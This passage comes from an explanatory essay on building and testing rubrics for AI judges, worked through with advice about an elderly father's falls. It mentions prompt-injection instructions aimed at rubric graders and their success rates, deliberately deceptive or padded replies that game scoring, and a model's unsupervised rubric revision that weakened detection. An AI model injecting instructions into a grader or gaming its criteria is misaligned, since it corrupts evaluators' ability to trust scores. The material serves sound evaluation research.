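The judge also needs a way to report that it can't decide. Nagl distinguishes "not met", "not applicable", "uncertain" and "check failed". The software that Rao and Callison-Burch describe lets a developer skip a criterion the judge can't assess, count it as zero, or give part of the points. This choice can change the score a great deal. Suppose a reply earns 8 of the 12 points in the other criteria and the judge is unsure about row 1, which is worth 6. Skipping row 1 gives 8 out of 12, or 67%, while counting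 it as zero gives 8 out of 18, or 44%. An expert should settle doubts about a row this important.

Here is how the earlier replies score, with nothing awarded in row 9:

| Reply | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Rows for its route | Sum | After ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Improved A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
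| D | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

Reply C now fails. It tells her to have a doctor look into the falls but doesn't mention the tablet, and it names other arrangements without comparing them.

### Replies that take another route

Reply D advises the woman to wait, so questions about her spare room don't yet arise. Nagl gives a legal example of the same difficulty. Question A is worth four points and step B six, but a candidate gives a defensible answer to A that makes B unnecessary. Marking the script out of ten penalises a sound answer, while marking it out of four gives full marks for less work.

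Rows 7 and 8 avoid both results by setting aside six separate points for replies that advise waiting, the same number as the other route has. Nagl's principle is that routes should carry equal weight for equal performance, however many steps each has.

The judge has to identify which route a reply takes before scoring the rows. Some replies will contradict themselves, for example by telling her both to decide nothing yet and to put his house on the market. Under Nagl's rule, the judge must not pick whichever route scores best. An expert should look at such a reply instead.

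An expert should also look at any route that nobody foresaw. For example, a reply might only plan a conversation for her to have with her father, with good questions in a sensible order. It recommends no arrangement and doesn't advise waiting, so neither set of rows fits. If the experts think this approach is sound, they add it as a third route with six points of its own.

### Charging for a mistake once

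Suppose a reply wrongly assumes that the father's doctor has already ruled out the tablet. It concludes that the falls will continue and recommends moving him in. The reply loses the points in row 1 for this mistake, but the judge should then score rows 4 to 6 as if the assumption were true, because the reply's comparison of her house with carers in his can still be careful. If the reply then claims that he'll be safe alone in her house all day, that is a new mistake, and it can lose the points in row 3.

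Penalties can also count the same fault twice. An earlier version of the rubric took off three points for treating the falls as part of old age. Combined with the present row 1, that penalty would make a reply lose nine points for one sentence. A ceiling avoids this, because once it applies, the lost points no longer affect the score. The improved Reply A would get 4 whether its sum was 8 or 14.

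Nagl wants examiners to list in advance the errors that fail a script outright. Applying the list still takes judgement, and each decision needs a reason. The judge should quote the offending passage, and a program can check that it is in the reply. But a judge could quote "stop the tablet" from "don't stop the tablet without asking the doctor", so someone also has to read the quotation in context.

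### A small allowance for overall quality

Row 9 covers good qualities that the list omits. Nagl rejects a pool of points that markers can award on a general impression, because a second marker can't check those awards. Nagl accepts a pool if it is capped, for instance at a tenth of the points, if what it rewards is specified, and if markers give a written reason for using it. Nagl suggests using it for how well an answer weighs the issues or for a sound solution that nobody foresaw.

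"Gives her a way to raise her husband's doubts without making him the villain" would be enough for a point because another expert can find the passage and disagree, but "Reads well" would not. Reply D gets no points here because its insight about the tablet has already earned nine points in rows 1 and 7.

If a reply takes a route that is missing from the rubric, two points can't make up for the omission, so the experts add routes separately. If the same reason keeps appearing in row 9, it should probably have its own row. Nagl ranks this component below a rubric that ties every point to a stated step, and lists it among the designs that need testing.

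### Testing on the other forty replies

The experts first mark the 40 unused replies independently. McKeown and Lenarcic Biss advise that, if the same markers are used, reliability should be tested on different work from the samples used to develop the rubric. They treat a reliability coefficient below 0.7 as weak, though it may be good enough for feedback to one student. With only 40 replies, the estimate of agreement is rough. If two experts agree on row 1 for 34 of them, the 95% interval for their rate of agreement runs from about 71% to 93%.

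The developer then compares the automated judge with each expert, row by row, and separates cases where the judge is too strict from cases where it is too lenient, because a judge may err either way. Goel and colleagues' judges of research plans agreed with experts on 89 to 98% of the items that the experts said a plan had failed, but were stricter than the experts about what counted as satisfied. In *CalibratedRubric* (2026), judges of legal answers were more lenient than people, accepting 55.6 to 62.9% of criteria where people accepted 47.1%.

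An overall accuracy figure can hide how often a rubric fails correct work or passes flawed work. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric that passed only 5.6% of correct security reports and failed 98.6% of flawed ones. This almost useless rubric would be 89% accurate on a test set in which 90% of reports are flawed.

Sometimes two verdicts are both defensible, for example when the experts split over whether a reply deserves 2 or 4 points in row 2. If they had to choose one, the judge would look wrong for giving the other. Nagl recommends accepting either, and cites research in which judges selected by comparison with forced single labels performed up to 31% worse.

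The next test is whether rubric totals agree with experts' overall preferences. The experts compare pairs of the unused replies without seeing the rubric or the scores, and the developer counts how often the preferred reply has the higher total. The experts' choices are imperfect evidence too. *SurveyLens* (2026), a benchmark for literature surveys written by AI, suggests that headings and section titles partly swayed experts who were supposed to compare content. Removing the formatting before the comparison would reduce this problem.

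The last test uses replies whose scores the developer can predict. Nagl's list adapts easily to the father:

- An empty reply, an off-topic one and a copy of the woman's question should score close to zero.
- A paraphrase of Reply B should still score 10.
- Reply D without its advice about the tablet should lose most of its points.
- A reply with an added instruction to the judge should gain nothing. In research that Nagl cites, such instructions succeeded in 56.9% of attempts against rubric-based graders.
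- A padded reply should not score higher than the original.

These tests are necessary even when the judges agree. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) had a model write replies that aimed for a high score on a criterion while violating its intent. Judges agreed more under one set of rubrics than under another (coefficients of 0.56 and 0.32), but more of these replies also fooled the scoring judge (52% compared with 30%).

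### A padded reply gains four points

Suppose the rubric passes every test except the one for padding. Reply E, one of the 40, advises a review of the tablet, tells the woman to ask her father, and proposes a trial stay. It scores 10. The developer adds 400 words with no further advice, only a list of six kinds of housing for older people and a remark that any change will affect the woman's work and marriage. The judge gives the longer version 14.

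The two extra verdicts are in rows 4 and 5. To find out whether the judge or the wording is at fault, the developer asks the experts to apply the rubric to the padded reply. Two of the three also award the four points, although all three consider the extra text worthless. A stronger judge would therefore not solve the problem. "Considers" and "compares" are too easy to satisfy, so the experts rewrite both rows:

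| Row | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Considers what the plan would mean for her job or marriage | Suggests how to handle a specific effect of the plan on her job or marriage |
| 5 | Compares the plan with at least one other arrangement | Gives a reason for preferring the plan to at least one other arrangement |

The padded reply's score falls back to 10. Stricter wording could also take points from good replies, so the developer checks those too. Suppose the experts had judged that 12 of the 40 replies deserved the points in row 5, and 11 still receive them. The twelfth only hints at its reason, and the experts accept that it loses the points. The developer has now used the 40 replies to help write the rubric, so the final test needs new ones.

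Research suggests that this kind of repair helps but does not fix every problem. Roy and colleagues added clauses that state what not to reward and limit the score for certain faults. The share of deceptive replies that succeeded fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges hardly changed. A model identified the successful deceptions, and when people checked the cases it had flagged, it was right only 72.7% of the time.

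### Learning criteria from preferences

A developer with thousands of past comparisons could use software to find the reasons behind people's preferences. Sun and colleagues extracted criteria from nearly 37,000 pairs of responses in which people had preferred one to the other. Their system learned how much weight to give each criterion and which criteria suit which requests. It also wrote new criteria for the pairs it still got wrong. For a new request, it selects six criteria before seeing any response.

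On RubricBench, the test built from pairs that tend to mislead judges, the same judge chose the preferred response 59.0% of the time with criteria it wrote itself, 82.8% with the learned criteria and 83.1% with human criteria. The gap between learned and human criteria is about three pairs out of 1,147. Better criteria may not explain the whole improvement, because the system also compares the two responses on each criterion and uses learned weights.

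Human rubrics were still ahead on safety (92.5% compared with 83.8%), the category closest to the case of the father's tablet. A learned collection may well contain a criterion about medical caution, but is less likely to have one about falls that began after a new blood-pressure tablet.

Roy and colleagues also extracted criteria from preferences, and found that some criteria distinguished between responses without predicting which one people preferred. For example, two responses may differ in length, but the longer one might win only half the time. Keeping only the criteria that predicted people's choices raised a judge's accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%, about level with the best rival method. The rivals ranged from 67.5% to 68.7%.

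They exclude hard safety requirements from this approach because those should override preferences. Row 1 is such a requirement. If most people liked Reply A's warmth and few replies mentioned the tablet, a preference-based filter could keep a criterion for warmth and drop the one for medical review.

*CalibratedRubric* uses no human choices. It estimates how reliably several judges agree on each criterion and drops the criteria on which they don't agree reliably. On the legal tasks of JudgmentBench, this raised agreement with human verdicts from 0.604 to 0.743. The method needs at least three judges, and it leaves less of the original rubric in use. Row 2 would be an obvious candidate for deletion, because it is hard to judge whether the father's answer could change the plan. Deleting it would increase agreement between the judges, but the rubric would no longer cover his wishes.

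Rewriting the disputed criteria made Han and Kim's judges agree more with one another but no more with experts, so it is safer to show those criteria to the doctor, the social worker and the carers' adviser instead.

### Who may change the rubric

The people who would take responsibility for the advice should write the criteria. A language model can write a first draft, but Nagl wants it to label each criterion with its source and flag any that rests on an assumption an expert must confirm. The experts must then adopt the draft, including its weights.

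A simple vote is a risky way to decide which criteria to keep. For *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a benchmark of medical consultations, three experts voted on each proposed criterion, and they kept it if at least two were in favour. This works when the voters have similar knowledge, as those experts presumably did. On the father's panel, only the doctor may see why the tablet matters, so the other two could vote out row 1. Each expert should be able to keep a criterion in their own field by explaining it.

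Letting a model revise the rubric without human verdicts is riskier still. A model drafted the rubric that passed only 5.6% of correct security reports, and it required things the task didn't, such as advice on fixing the problems. Asgari and colleagues gave the model 36 reports labelled only pass or fail. Its revised rubric passed over 80% of correct reports, and 75% in the settings whose labels it hadn't been given.

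They then asked models to review the improved rubric for gaps and ambiguity, without labels. In two runs, Claude Opus removed a criterion requiring reports to mention every other real weakness, which it considered vague. The share of unexpected omissions that the rubric caught fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8% in the other. Tests written by the model didn't help with the original draft either. The judge gave the verdict the model intended on at least 71 of 72 test reports, but the rubric still failed 94% of correct reports. All the models that wrote, revised and applied these rubrics were Claude models, so others might behave differently.

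Any change to the rubric also means rescoring. If the developer marked one chatbot before rows 4 and 5 changed and another afterwards, the first could have up to four points for padding that the second couldn't get. Nagl's rule for examinations is to record the change, give the rubric a new version number, and mark every earlier script again on the altered criteria. For the father's replies, rescoring only the altered rows is enough if the judge scores each row in a separate call. If the judge reads the whole rubric at once, new wording in row 5 could change its score for row 2, so it has to score every row again.
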